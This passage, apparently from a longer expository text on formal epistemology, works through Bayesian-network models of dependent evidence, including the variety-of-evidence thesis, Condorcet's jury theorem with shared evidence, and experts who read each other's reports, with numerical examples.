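If errors are random, the contaminated sample is the better test, because an unreliable probe would probably read negative. A positive reading on it has exactly the same effect on H as a second positive reading from the river. If the bias is fixed, a positive reading on the contaminated sample is useless, because a probe with a positive bias would give one too. The clean sample is then decisive, because such a probe would wrongly read positive on it. An inspector who is unsure which kind of error to expect should use both samples.

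A theory of how the probe works can also be a reason to trust it. Bovens and Hartmann show that such a theory always strengthens the support a positive reading gives H if the theory is independent of H. It can weaken that support if the theory and H tend to be true together, as they may when both belong to one larger theory. Let the prior of H be 0.5 and a be 0.4. If the probe has reliability 0.70, independent of H, the probability of H after a positive reading is 0.87. Suppose an expert's theory raises the overall reliability to 0.72, averaging 0.80 if H is true and 0.64 if H is false. The probability of H after the reading is then only 0.86, because the probe is more reliable on average but less reliable when H is false, which is when a positive reading would mislead.

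### Two probes or two solvents

Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* distinguishes two ways evidence can vary. The instruments may differ, and so may the consequences they test. Combining these gives four designs. The likelihood ratios below assume a fixed bias and use the same s, the probability that a probe has a positive bias.

| Design | Likelihood ratio of two positive readings | Probability of H, fixed bias | Probability of H, random errors |
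|---|---|---|---|
| One probe, one solvent | (pr + s) / (qr + s) | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Two probes, one solvent | (pr² + 2prs + s²) / (qr² + 2qrs + s²) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One probe, two solvents | (p²r + s) / (q²r + s) | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Two probes, two solvents | (pr + s)² / (qr + s)² | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The last two columns use the earlier numbers (r, a and the prior are all 0.5, p = 0.2 and q = 0.01). With these, one positive reading raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.58.

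With a fixed bias, two probes are always better than one. For one solvent, adding a second probe multiplies the weight of a truthful agreement by r + 2s and the weight of a fluke by s, which is smaller. For two solvents, the comparison depends on the sign of

r(p + q − 2pq) + s(2 − p − q)

and both brackets are positive because p and q lie between 0 and 1. Two probes with two solvents are also always better than one probe with one solvent.

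The thesis fails for the solvents. With one probe, testing a second solvent is better than retesting the first exactly if rpq > s(1 − p − q). With two probes, the condition is (r² + 2rs)pq > s²(1 − p − q). Both conditions hold if p + q is at least 1, but neither holds in the example. If the factory is the only likely source of a solvent, proving that the solvent is present nearly proves the discharge. A second reading is then more useful for confirming the first solvent than for looking for another that may well be absent.

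The condition p + q < 1 is normal. Claveau and Grenier point to a review of medical screening tests, which found that tests are more often good at identifying healthy people than at detecting sick ones. They calculate that repeating the same consequence is better in 28% of all combinations of the four parameters with one probe, and in 18% with two. These percentages do not estimate how often scientists encounter such combinations.

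Unlike the failures in Bovens and Hartmann's comparison of one probe with two, these failures also do not depend on poor instruments. Claveau and Grenier give an example in which the instrument is reliable with probability 0.75, a and p are 0.33, q is 0.01 and the prior is 0.5. The first positive reading raises the probability of H to 0.79. A second positive reading from the same instrument, for a different consequence, lowers it to 0.67, because the probability that the instrument has a positive bias rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first reading and to 0.67 after the second.

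If errors are random instead, the same second reading raises the probability of H to 0.80. Both calculations use the same graph, prior, r, a, p and q. They differ only in whether an unreliable instrument is assumed to repeat its mistake, and that assumption determines whether the second reading is evidence for or against H. Whether to reuse an instrument therefore depends on the probability tables as well as the graph, and the important entries are those that describe how the instrument fails.

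### Instruments that share some of their faults

Two probes of different makes may still contain the same type of sensor, just as OPERA and ICARUS used different detectors but the same beam. The probes' reliabilities are then dependent but not identical, so the graph needs a link between REL1 and REL2.

Claveau measures the degree of independence by a number d between 0 (a single shared reliability) and 1 (full independence). The probability that both probes are reliable is r¹⁺ᵈ, which goes from r at d = 0 to r² at d = 1. The probabilities that both have a positive bias or both a negative one follow the same pattern. The probabilities of the remaining combinations are set so that each probe's own chances of being reliable or biased don't change with d. With this measure, support for H can fall as d rises, but only if r is below about 0.18, and full independence always gives more support than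 full sharing. Claveau suggests that this may be more a warning against very weak sources than a refutation of the thesis.

Claveau and Grenier found more failures when the probes test different consequences. Increasing d can then reduce support whatever the value of r. They also varied how independent the consequences themselves are, and concluded that the thesis is only a rule of thumb with frequent exceptions.

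Landes replies that the trouble comes from the way Claveau measures independence. For some values, the formulas produce negative probabilities. With r = 0.025, a = 0.9 and d = 0.2, the probability that the first probe is reliable and the second has a positive bias is about −0.03%. Landes adds that under Claveau and Grenier's measure for consequences, making the consequences more independent also changes their individual probabilities, so other things are not held equal.

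Some of Claveau's failures involve only legitimate probabilities but still describe an odd situation. Take r = 0.05 and a = 0.8, so a positive bias is four times as common as a negative one. At d = 0.5, if one probe is reliable, the other has a negative bias with probability 0.49 and a positive bias with probability only 0.29. It is hard to think of two real instruments related in this way. The failure is also very small. With a prior of 0.5, the probability of H is 0.516 at d = 0, 0.515 at d = 0.5 and 0.532 at d = 1.

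Landes proposes a linear mix of full sharing and full independence, in which the probes are independent with probability λ and otherwise share a single reliability. An inspector who doesn't know whether the two makes contain the same sensor is in roughly this position. The probability of two positive readings is then linear in λ, both if H is true and if H is false. The ratio of two such functions either rises throughout or falls throughout, so comparing its values at λ = 0 and λ = 1 is enough to tell which.

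If unreliable probes have a fixed bias, full independence gives more support than full sharing, so every increase in λ also gives more support. The same reasoning applies when the probes test different solvents. If errors are random, the direction depends on Bovens and Hartmann's condition, as before. Landes's measure thus removes the failures that came from intermediate degrees, but not the cases in which testing one solvent twice is better.

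Measures other than these two are possible, since two three-valued variables have nine joint probabilities and one number cannot describe every way the probes could share faults. An inspector who knows something about how the probes are built can put that knowledge directly into the table for REL1 and REL2.

### Good instruments that err and biased ones that sometimes don't

The models so far assume that a reliable instrument never makes a mistake. In medicine, even a well-run trial sometimes finds an effect that doesn't exist or misses a real one. Osimani and Landes model this situation in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*. In their model, a reliable study is subject only to random error. A biased study, perhaps one paid for by a drug company, is more likely to report that the drug works, whether or not it does, but it can still come out negative.

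Let t be the probability that a reliable study is positive if the drug works, and f the probability if it doesn't. Let b and c be the corresponding probabilities for a biased study, with b greater than t and c greater than f. We can compare two studies from one research group, which share a reliability variable, with two from separate groups.

1. If the drug works, a single study is positive with probability m₁ = rt + (1 − r)b. Two studies from separate groups are both positive with probability m₁².
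2. Two from the same group are both positive with probability rt² + (1 − r)b², which equals m₁² + r(1 − r)(b − t)². Shared reliability makes agreement more likely.
3. If the drug doesn't work, the corresponding probabilities are m₀² and m₀² + r(1 − r)(c − f)², where m₀ = rf + (1 − r)c.
4. Separate groups give more support if sharing raises the probability of agreement by a larger proportion when the drug doesn't work, that is, if (c − f)/m₀ > (b − t)/m₁.
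5. Multiplying out, most terms cancel and leave ct > bf, or

t/f > b/c

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio of a positive result from a reliable study, and the right-hand side is the same ratio for a biased study. Separate groups are better exactly when the biased study is worse at distinguishing good drugs from bad ones. The probability r that a study is reliable no longer appears, so which design is better does not depend on how common bias is.

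Suppose a reliable study has a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16. If a biased study always detects a drug that works, using the same group twice is better only if the biased study's false positive rate is between 5% and 6.25%. Even then the gain is tiny. With a 6% rate and r = 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 269 for one group and 268 for two. The full paper, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), concludes that the thesis fails in a much smaller area than in the earlier models, and that it holds in most realistic cases, where biased studies are very biased.

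The paper also criticizes Bovens and Hartmann's model because every further positive reading from a probe makes the probe more credible, so a long run of identical results never looks "too good to be true". In Osimani and Landes's model, a long run can be a sign of bias, since a reliable study should occasionally miss. Suppose, as before, that a reliable study is positive 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A biased study is positive 98% of the time either way, and r and the prior are both 0.5. One positive study raises the probability that the drug works to 0.63. A second from the same group lowers it to 0.62, and after ten positive studies out of ten it is 0.53. Two positive studies from separate groups raise it to 0.75.

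In practice, few people know these probabilities exactly. With random errors and a = 0.2, one probe is better if r is below 0.375 and two are better if it is above, so someone who can say only that r is between 0.1 and 0.5 cannot tell which to choose. Some statisticians represent such a person's belief by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Landes and Destercke (2025) show, in *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, that the variety-of-evidence thesis then splits into the claim that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly and the claim that it leaves less uncertainty about the hypothesis. They find that both claims can fail, for different parameter values and different reasons, and that nobody could have predicted the failures without doing the calculations.

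## Friends with one forecast and jurors with one body of evidence

Two probes that share a fault can still take separate readings of the river, but people often rely on the same reading. Pilditch and colleagues imagine someone who wants to know whether there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. Two friends, Alex and Jessie, both think there will be. Neither is a meteorologist, and they may have looked at different forecasts or heard the same one on the radio.

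Let H be the hypothesis that a storm is coming, with a prior of 0.5. Forecasts are right 80% of the time, whether or not a storm is coming. The friends are right 80% of the time about what the forecast was, and otherwise they report the opposite. If they heard one forecast, E, the graph is the one for shared evidence, in which H has an arrow to E and E has an arrow to each report. If each of them looked at a different forecast, it is

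```
  ↗ E1 → REP1
H
  ↘ E2 → REP2
```

Alex's report alone supports a storm equally in both graphs. If a storm is coming, Alex can say "storm" because the forecast was right and Alex repeated it correctly (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or because the forecast was wrong and Alex got it backwards (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), for a total probability of 0.68. If no storm is coming, the probability of a "storm" report is 0.32. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.68/0.32 = 2.125, and the report raises belief in a storm from 0.50 to 0.68.

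If each friend saw a separate forecast, the reports are independent given H, so each further "storm" multiplies the odds by 2.125. When they all saw the same forecast, the calculation has to sum over what that forecast might have said.

1. If the forecast was for a storm, n friends all say "storm" with probability 0.8ⁿ. If it wasn't, they all say so with probability 0.2ⁿ.
2. If a storm is coming, the forecast was for a storm with probability 0.8, so the n reports have probability 0.8 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.2ⁿ.
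3. If no storm is coming, they have probability 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.2ⁿ.
4. For two friends these are 0.52 and 0.16, so belief is 0.52/0.68 = 0.76. For three they are 0.411 and 0.109, so belief is 0.79.

| "Storm" reports | Shared: probability that the forecast was for a storm | Shared: probability of a storm | Separate: probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
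| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reports of one forecast can never push belief past 0.80. Since E screens off the reports from H, the listener's belief in a storm is an average of 0.8 (the probability of a storm if the forecast was for one) and 0.2 (the probability if it wasn't), weighted by how likely each forecast is given the reports. An average can't exceed its largest member, so more friends can only make the listener surer of what the forecast was. The ceiling depends on the prior. Where storms come on one day in ten, a storm forecast raises the probability of a storm to only 31%, and no number of friends repeating the forecast can raise it further.

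A listener who reads the forecast can therefore ignore the friends' reports. If it predicts a storm, the listener's belief in a storm is 0.80, however many friends have reported one. If it predicts a clear day, that belief is 0.20, and the listener concludes that Alex and Jessie both misreported the forecast. If the friends saw separate forecasts, reading Alex's makes Alex's report irrelevant but leaves Jessie's as useful as before. If Alex's forecast predicts a storm, combining it with Jessie's report gives 0.89.

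Pilditch and colleagues also ask what to do if the friends heard the same forecast but had reasons of their own as well. They leave the question open, but a small network can answer it. Suppose each friend also looks at the sky, which indicates the right weather 80% of the time, independently for each friend given H. When sky and forecast agree, the friend reports what they indicate with probability 0.8. When they disagree, the friend tosses a coin. One, two and three "storm" reports then give H probabilities of 0.68, 0.80 and 0.87, between the figures for shared and separate forecasts. The probability is no longer capped at 0.80, because the path from H through each friend's view of the sky stays open after the listener has read the forecast. A listener who has read a forecast of a storm and then hears Alex agree should move from 0.80 to 0.84.

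### Arguments and the people who make them

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) applies the chain H → E → REP to expert opinion. A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, and a listener assigns the geologist's claim a probability of 90% and the boy's 10%. Then both present equally good, full technical cases with references that check out, and the geologist's advantage nearly disappears. But learning that two speakers have the same credentials does not weaken a listener's reasons for preferring a detailed argument to one that contains leaps of faith.

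Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a graph in which the truth of a claim tends to produce arguments for it, and the arguments produce the expert's belief:

```
TRUTH → ARGUMENT → EXPERT'S BELIEF
```

The argument corresponds to the forecast and the expert to Alex. Someone who has only the expert's opinion can infer that good arguments probably exist, but having the argument itself blocks the only path from the opinion to the truth. Yudkowsky's numerical example is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. The probability that the pavement is slippery is 9% given that it is night, 90% given that the sprinkler is on, and still 90% given both. The 9% figure doesn't lower the 90%, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

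In practice the screening is only partial, and Yudkowsky gives two reasons. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take an intuition built over thirty years of experience. The economist Robin Hanson adds in a comment that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. These reasons correspond to different graphs and have different effects.

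Undisclosed reasons and knowledge of counterevidence work like the friends' view of the sky. They provide another path from the truth to the expert's belief, so the expert's opinion can take the listener beyond what the stated argument supports. An argument that the listener only half understands is more like a forecast in a foreign language. The listener has observed a noisy child of E, the middle node of the chain, and this does not block the chain. Suppose the listener has a 90% chance of reading the forecast correctly and takes it to be for a storm. The listener's belief in a storm is then 0.74. If Alex, who speaks the language, also says "storm", that belief rises to 0.78 because Alex helps to establish what the forecast was, but it still can't pass 0.80.

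When challenged about the graph in *Eliezer, where do your strong claims about the causal structure*, Yudkowsky replies that the graph describes what people should attend to, and he adds arrows from noise and bias into the expert's belief. Noise and bias make that belief weaker evidence for someone who hasn't seen the argument. But the new arrows add no path between the belief and the truth, so someone who has seen and understood the whole argument can ignore the expert's bias as well as the expert's fame.

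Some philosophers defend screening in the opposite direction, where an expert's opinion screens off the evidence behind it. If an expert knows a piece of evidence and has weighed it properly, the expert's degree of belief already reflects it, so a layperson who has adopted that belief should not count the evidence again. *A puzzle about experts, evidential screening-off and conditionalization* argues that this rule sometimes leads to very unintuitive conclusions, but that rejecting it means giving up either deference to experts or ordinary Bayesian updating. In the chain H → E → REP, the evidence and the report can each screen the other off from H only when the report reveals exactly what the evidence was. A report from a friend who never misreports a forecast is as informative as the forecast itself, but Alex is wrong one time in five, so Alex's report does not screen off the forecast.

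### Condorcet's theorem

A jury is a larger group of people in the position of Alex and Jessie. The best-known result about such groups is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, published in 1785. An odd number of people vote on a yes/no question that has a correct answer. The theorem has two premises:

- **Competence:** whatever the truth is, each voter is right with the same probability p, which is more than one half.
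- **Independence:** the votes are independent given the truth.

Condorcet's jury theorem states that if voters are independently right with the same probability p, and p is above one half, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and tends to 1. With p = 0.6, three voters are all right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. The limit of 1 follows from the law of large numbers, because the proportion of correct votes in a very large group settles near p.

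Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters are each independently right with probability 0.51, the majority is right with probability 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that one of the premises is false, since otherwise modern democracies would almost never be wrong on a factual question with two answers. They think the false premise is independence. People who never influence one another can still depend on the same things, so secret ballots don't guarantee that votes are independent.

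### One body of evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, ask what the premise of independence requires of a graph. It requires the truth to have an arrow to each vote, with nothing else in common between them, like the three people who each saw the river from a different place. Each new juror would then have to bring a new item of evidence. Real jurors all sit through the same trial, and the law tells them to ignore anything they learnt elsewhere. So the graph should be

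```
            ↗ VOTE1
H → E → VOTE2
            ↘ VOTE3
```

where H is the hypothesis that the defendant is guilty and E is everything the jurors saw and heard in court, including the defendant's manner. The votes are now independent given E but not given H. Dietrich and List ask the reader to imagine knowing that a defendant is guilty and then learning that ten jurors have voted "not guilty". Under Condorcet's premise this would reveal nothing about the eleventh. In fact it suggests that the evidence was misleading, which makes the eleventh likely to vote "not guilty" too.

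They define misleading evidence using an imaginary ideal observer, who draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence but does not know the truth. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, the ideal observer may well conclude that the person is guilty. The probability that each juror agrees with the ideal observer is above one half and can vary with the evidence.

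Suppose the evidence is misleading in one trial in ten, whether or not the defendant is guilty, and each juror has a 0.7 probability of reading it as the ideal observer would. A single juror is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Let M be the probability that a majority of the jury agrees with the ideal observer. The verdict is correct if the majority agrees with the observer and the evidence is sound, or if the majority disagrees and the evidence is misleading, so the probability of a correct verdict is 0.9M + 0.1(1 − M) = 0.1 + 0.8M.

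| Jurors | Correct majority, separate evidence | Correct majority, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.727 |
| 11 | 0.868 | 0.837 |
| 101 | over 0.999 | 0.900 |

The middle column applies Condorcet's theorem to jurors who are also right with probability 0.66 but have evidence of their own. With three jurors, having separate evidence makes a negligible difference. As the jury grows, M tends to 1, and the probability of a correct verdict tends to 0.9, the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Dietrich and List prove that this holds in general. Enlarging a jury reduces errors in reading the evidence but cannot correct misleading evidence. Earlier models, in which votes depended on leaders or schools of thought, had usually found that dependence slows the approach to certainty but does not prevent it.

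The same ceiling limits what an observer may believe after a verdict. Let the prior probability of guilt be 0.5. With separate evidence, twelve "guilty" votes out of twelve make guilt 99.97% probable. With shared evidence they make it 90% probable, and ten million unanimous jurors could not raise it further. If r is the prior probability of guilt, s₁ the probability that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and s₀ the probability that it points to innocence when the defendant is innocent, the limit is

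1 / (1 + [(1 − r)/r] × [(1 − s₀)/s₁])

which is the probability of guilt given that the ideal observer would say "guilty". A court that convicts only above 95% could never convict on evidence of this quality, whatever the jury did. Nor would unanimity help much in a large jury. Dietrich and List show that once the jury is big enough, a split close to the one to expect from competent jurors, here 70 to 30, supports guilt as strongly as a unanimous vote.

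Even the limit of 0.9 is optimistic, because it assumes that jurors are better than chance at reading every body of evidence. Some evidence, such as a statistic that nearly everyone misunderstands, would lead an ideal observer to the truth but mislead most ordinary people. Jurors may also have things in common besides the evidence.

### Four kinds of independent opinion

In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four conditions that "independent" can refer to when people's opinions depend on many things, and prove which causal graphs guarantee each condition. All four proofs assume that no opinion causes another, which excludes followers who copy a leader.

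Opinions are *unconditionally independent* if one person's opinion is no guide to another's. This is almost always false of competent people, whose opinions all tend towards the truth. It holds if the opinions have no common causes at all, and Dietrich and Spiekermann found a plausible case. An intelligence agency knows that two suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. One agent watches each suspect, and the agents can't communicate. With C1 and C2 for the suspects' departures and H for the meeting, the graph is

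```
VOTE1 ← C1 → H ← C2 → VOTE2
```

The collider at H blocks the path, so the agents' opinions are independent. Learning whether the meeting took place opens the path. If there was no meeting but one agent thought there would be, that agent's suspect probably went out and the other suspect stayed at home.

Opinions are *independent given the truth* if the truth is their only common cause:

```
VOTE1 ← H → VOTE2
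```

This is Condorcet's premise, and it fails as soon as anything else affects two opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann's example is the weather. If sunshine makes jurors see the good in people, the graph becomes

```
        H
      ↙   ↘
 VOTE1     VOTE2
      ↖   ↗
     WEATHER
```

This graph has the same shape as the graph for one probe used twice. Even if we know the defendant is innocent, one juror's "innocent" vote is evidence of sunshine, which makes another juror's "innocent" vote more likely. The weather is unrelated to guilt, but it makes the votes dependent, just as shared evidence does.

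The remedy is to hold fixed everything that affects more than one person. Opinions are *independent given their common causes* whenever no opinion causes another. In the weather graph, the common causes are the truth and the weather, and in the jury graph they are the truth and the evidence. No other condition on the graph is necessary, so this is the easiest of the four to defend. But it isn't always enough for a jury theorem, because what has to be independent there is the jurors' *being right*, and that depends on the truth as well as on their opinions. Suppose a defendant bought cyanide. The purchase influences the jurors, and it also made the poisoning possible:

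```
           H
           ↑
VOTE1 ← CYANIDE → VOTE2
```

Suppose that, given the purchase, the defendant is guilty with probability 0.8, and each juror votes "guilty" with probability 0.9, independently of the other jurors and of whether the defendant is guilty. Each juror is then right with probability 0.74. If their successes were independent, two jurors would both be right 55% of the time. They are actually both right 65% of the time, because the defendant's guilt or innocence determines whether both "guilty" votes are correct.

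Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore also hold the truth fixed, and call the truth and the common causes the "problem" that the group faces. Opinions are *independent given the problem* unless the truth is a joint effect of the opinions, or of things that each influence only one opinion. The cyanide graph passes this test, but the graph of the two agents fails it, as do self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a bank run caused by a widespread belief that it will happen.

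### Easy problems and hard ones

Holding the whole problem fixed makes independence plausible but undermines Condorcet's other premise, that jurors are competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of an innocent defendant who happens to look exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Jurors who are right in most trials will nearly all be wrong in this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), independence is plausible only if one fixes many facts and competence only if one fixes few, so the two premises are almost never true together.

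The revised theorem in Dietrich and Spiekermann's 2012 paper allows voters to be worse than chance on some problems. It assumes that voters are independent given the problem, that they all have the same competence on any one problem, and that this competence "tends to exceed" one half, meaning that for any x > 0, a competence of 0.5 + x is at least as common as a competence of 0.5 − x. Under these assumptions, larger groups are at least as likely to be right as smaller ones. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority tends to the share of easy problems (competence above one half) plus half the share of problems on which competence is exactly one half. If a panel of economic advisers faces easy problems 80% of the time and hard ones (competence below one half) the rest, adding advisers brings the panel's accuracy towards 0.8.

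Suppose voters have competence 0.7 on easy problems and 0.3 on hard ones, and let M be the probability that the majority is right on an easy problem. By symmetry, the majority is right on a hard problem with probability 1 − M. If e is the share of easy problems, the majority is right overall with probability eM + (1 − e)(1 − M), which equals (1 − e) + (2e − 1)M. M grows with the size of the group, so the overall probability rises if e is above one half and falls if it is below. In Dietrich and List's jury, e = 0.9.

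Without the condition on pairs, a larger group can be less accurate than a single voter. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are hard, with competence 0.49. The condition fails because a competence of 0.49 occurs and 0.51 never does. A single voter is right 74% of the time, the majority of 101 voters 71%, and the majority of 10,001 only 51%, because a very large group is almost always wrong on the hard problems. The condition is hard to check for a real jury or panel. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to think that easy problems outnumber hard ones, which is that people who noticed they were usually wrong could reverse their opinions. But people would first have to find out whether their past verdicts were right, which jurors rarely do.

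The revised theorem also changes the case for letting a group talk. Critics of deliberation are right that it destroys independence given the truth, but it can also make each member more accurate. Suppose three friends each faithfully repeat a different forecast that is right 80% of the time. The majority of the three is right about 90% of the time. If the friends compare forecasts first and each adopts the majority view, each of them is right about 90% of the time. A listener then learns nothing by asking a second friend, but one friend's answer is as reliable as the majority was before they talked. This gain isn't guaranteed, because talk can also spread misleading evidence to people who would not otherwise have encountered it.

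Condorcet's own conclusion still holds if evidence is unlimited. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a series of doctors who each run a new test on one patient. Even then, something in the patient's physiology might spoil every test, and adding more doctors would not reveal it.

### What a correlation leaves out

Statisticians often summarize the dependence between voters in one number, the correlation between one voter being right and another being right. If each is right with probability p and both are right with probability b, the correlation is (b − p²) / (p(1 − p)), which is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together. *Odds Law* converts the correlation c among n voters into an effective group size, n / (1 + (n − 1)c). *Bridging Dependence* (2026) makes a similar conversion for voters who follow a leader.

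The jurors with shared evidence are each right with probability 0.66, and any two of them are both right with probability 0.45, so their correlation is 0.064. In a second court, the evidence is sound but the room is hot on half of all days. The jurors there are each right with probability 0.78 on cool days and 0.54 on hot ones. Over all days, each juror is again right with probability 0.66 and any two are both right with probability 0.45, so the correlation is also 0.064. The effective group size is the same in both courts and stays below 16 however many jurors there are.

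| Jurors | Correct majority, evidence sometimes misleading | Correct majority, room sometimes hot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| 11 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| 101 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| 1,001 | 0.900 | 0.997 |

Heat makes the jurors less accurate but never worse than chance, so a large enough jury overcomes it. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule: as the group grows, the probability of a wrong majority tends to the probability that shared circumstances push each voter's chance of being right below one half. The correlation between votes does not determine that probability. Conversely, groups with different correlations can have equally accurate majorities, as *More, better or different?* (2024) points out. In an extreme case from the same paper, a bare majority is right on every question, for example exactly six of eleven members, so the majority never errs even though each member is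 barely better than a coin.

Alex and Jessie show why the graph matters even for two sources. Suppose neither has seen a forecast, and each instead looks out of a different window and applies rules that both learnt from the same teacher. With probability 0.36 the rules are sound and both friends are always right. Otherwise the rules are worthless and each friend is guessing. This is the shared reliability of the earlier one-probe graph, with r = 0.36 and a = 0.5. Both say "storm" with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.52 if a storm is coming, and with probability 0.16 if none is, the same figures as for the shared forecast. Every probability that involves only the storm and the two reports is the same in both stories, and so is the correlation of 0.26, so records of the weather and the friends' predictions could never show which story is true.

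The two stories lead to different conclusions when the listener learns something else. The table starts from two "storm" reports. In the story of the shared forecast, the friends used the newspaper forecast, while in the story of the shared teacher they have not seen it.

| What the listener then learns | Shared forecast | Shared teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| The newspaper forecast is for a storm | 0.80 | 0.93 |
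| The newspaper forecast is for a clear day | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| The teacher's rules are worthless | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Another friend with the same source says "storm" | 0.79 | 0.85 |

If the friends relied on the forecast, a listener who reads it can ignore their reports, so a forecast of a clear day lowers belief to 0.20. If they relied on the teacher's rules, the forecast is new evidence to weigh against their reports. Learning about the teacher changes a listener's belief only if the friends used those rules. As more friends with the same source agree, belief rises towards 0.80 if the source is a forecast. It rises towards 1 if the source is a teacher, because friends who were guessing would not keep agreeing.

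## An expert who has read another expert's report

Alex and Jessie could share a forecast or a teacher without ever speaking to each other. In direct dependence, one source hears the other before reporting. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, study this using the example of a plane crash possibly caused by sabotage. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, examine the crash site. When they work alone, each is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not there was sabotage. In one version, Bailey never sees Campbell's report, while in the other she accidentally gets access to it before finishing her own.

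Let H be the hypothesis of sabotage, with a prior of 0.5. If Bailey has read Campbell's report, the graph has an extra arrow:

```
  ↗ CAMPBELL
H   ↓
  ↘ BAILEY
```

Bailey's table must now cover each combination of the truth and Campbell's report. Pilditch and colleagues call it an open question how the numbers should change. For their example they assume that Bailey's error rate halves to 0.1 if Campbell's report is correct and doubles to 0.4 if it is wrong. The chance that Bailey says "sabotage" is then:

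| | Campbell said "sabotage" | Campbell said "no sabotage" |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| No sabotage | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Without the arrow, both entries in the first row would be 0.8 and both in the second row 0.2.

Suppose the investigators have only Bailey's report, which says "sabotage". They know that Bailey read Campbell's report, but not what it said.

1. If there was sabotage, Campbell was right with probability 0.8, and Bailey then says "sabotage" with probability 0.9. Campbell was wrong with probability 0.2, and Bailey then says it with probability 0.6. The total is 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84.
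2. If there was no sabotage, the total is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16.
3. The prior odds are even, so the probability of sabotage is 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.16) = 0.84. If Bailey had worked alone, it would be 0.80.

Now suppose we learn that Campbell reported "no sabotage". This combination of reports has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if there was sabotage and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if there wasn't, so the probability of sabotage is 0.60. Disagreeing reports from two equally good experts who worked independently would cancel out and leave it at 0.50. If Campbell reported "sabotage" instead, the two probabilities are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the probability of sabotage is 0.90. If the experts had worked independently and agreed, the two probabilities would be 0.64 and 0.04, and the probability of sabotage would be 0.94.

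| Reports | Bailey worked alone | Bailey read Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey "sabotage", Campbell's unknown | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Bailey "sabotage", Campbell "no sabotage" | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Both "sabotage" | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The last two rows depend on L, the likelihood ratio of the second report given the first. L is the probability of the second report given the first and H, divided by its probability given the first and not-H. For an expert who worked alone, L is 0.8/0.2 = 4. When Bailey has read Campbell's "sabotage" and agrees, L is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, because Bailey may be agreeing under Campbell's influence. When Bailey has read "no sabotage" and still says "sabotage", L is 0.6/0.1 = 6, because Bailey disagreed despite that influence.

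The first row is a weighted average of the other two. Someone who hears only Bailey's "sabotage" can infer a probability of 0.8 that Campbell said the same, so the average is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84.

Reading the report gives more weight to whatever Bailey says in a disagreement, so the arrow doesn't favour sabotage as such. If Bailey says "no sabotage" and Campbell says "sabotage", the probability of sabotage is 0.40.

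### Where the advantage comes from

Write g for Bailey's error rate after a correct report and b for her error rate after a wrong one. Campbell is right 80% of the time, so Bailey's overall error rate is 0.8g + 0.2b. The halving saves 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the doubling costs 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so Bailey's overall error rate falls from 0.20 to 0.16. That gain is the whole difference between 0.80 and 0.84. In general, Bailey's report alone is worth more than an independent expert's exactly if

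4g + b < 1

The advantage in the second row depends on the same condition. Both experts' error rates include the cases where both are wrong, so Bailey's is lower than Campbell's if and only if Bailey is right more often than Campbell when the two disagree.

Pilditch and colleagues asked 200 people to estimate g and b. The median answers were 0.15 and 0.36, which give Bailey's lone report a probability of 0.81. The mean answers were 0.21 and 0.38, which give 0.76 and turn the advantage into a disadvantage. (Most participants did not see any advantage in dependence, even where their own estimates implied one.)

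Reading another expert's verdict is not enough to produce the gain. Suppose Bailey's examination yields only a "yes" or "no" that is right 80% of the time, and she learns only Campbell's verdict. When the two conflict, she keeps her own with probability q. After a correct report, she errs only if her own finding was wrong and she keeps it, so her probability of error is g = 0.2q. After a wrong report, she avoids error only if her own finding was right and she keeps it, so her probability of error is b = 1 − 0.8q. Then 4g + b = 1 for every q, so Bailey is right 80% of the time whether she ignores Campbell, copies Campbell or does something in between.

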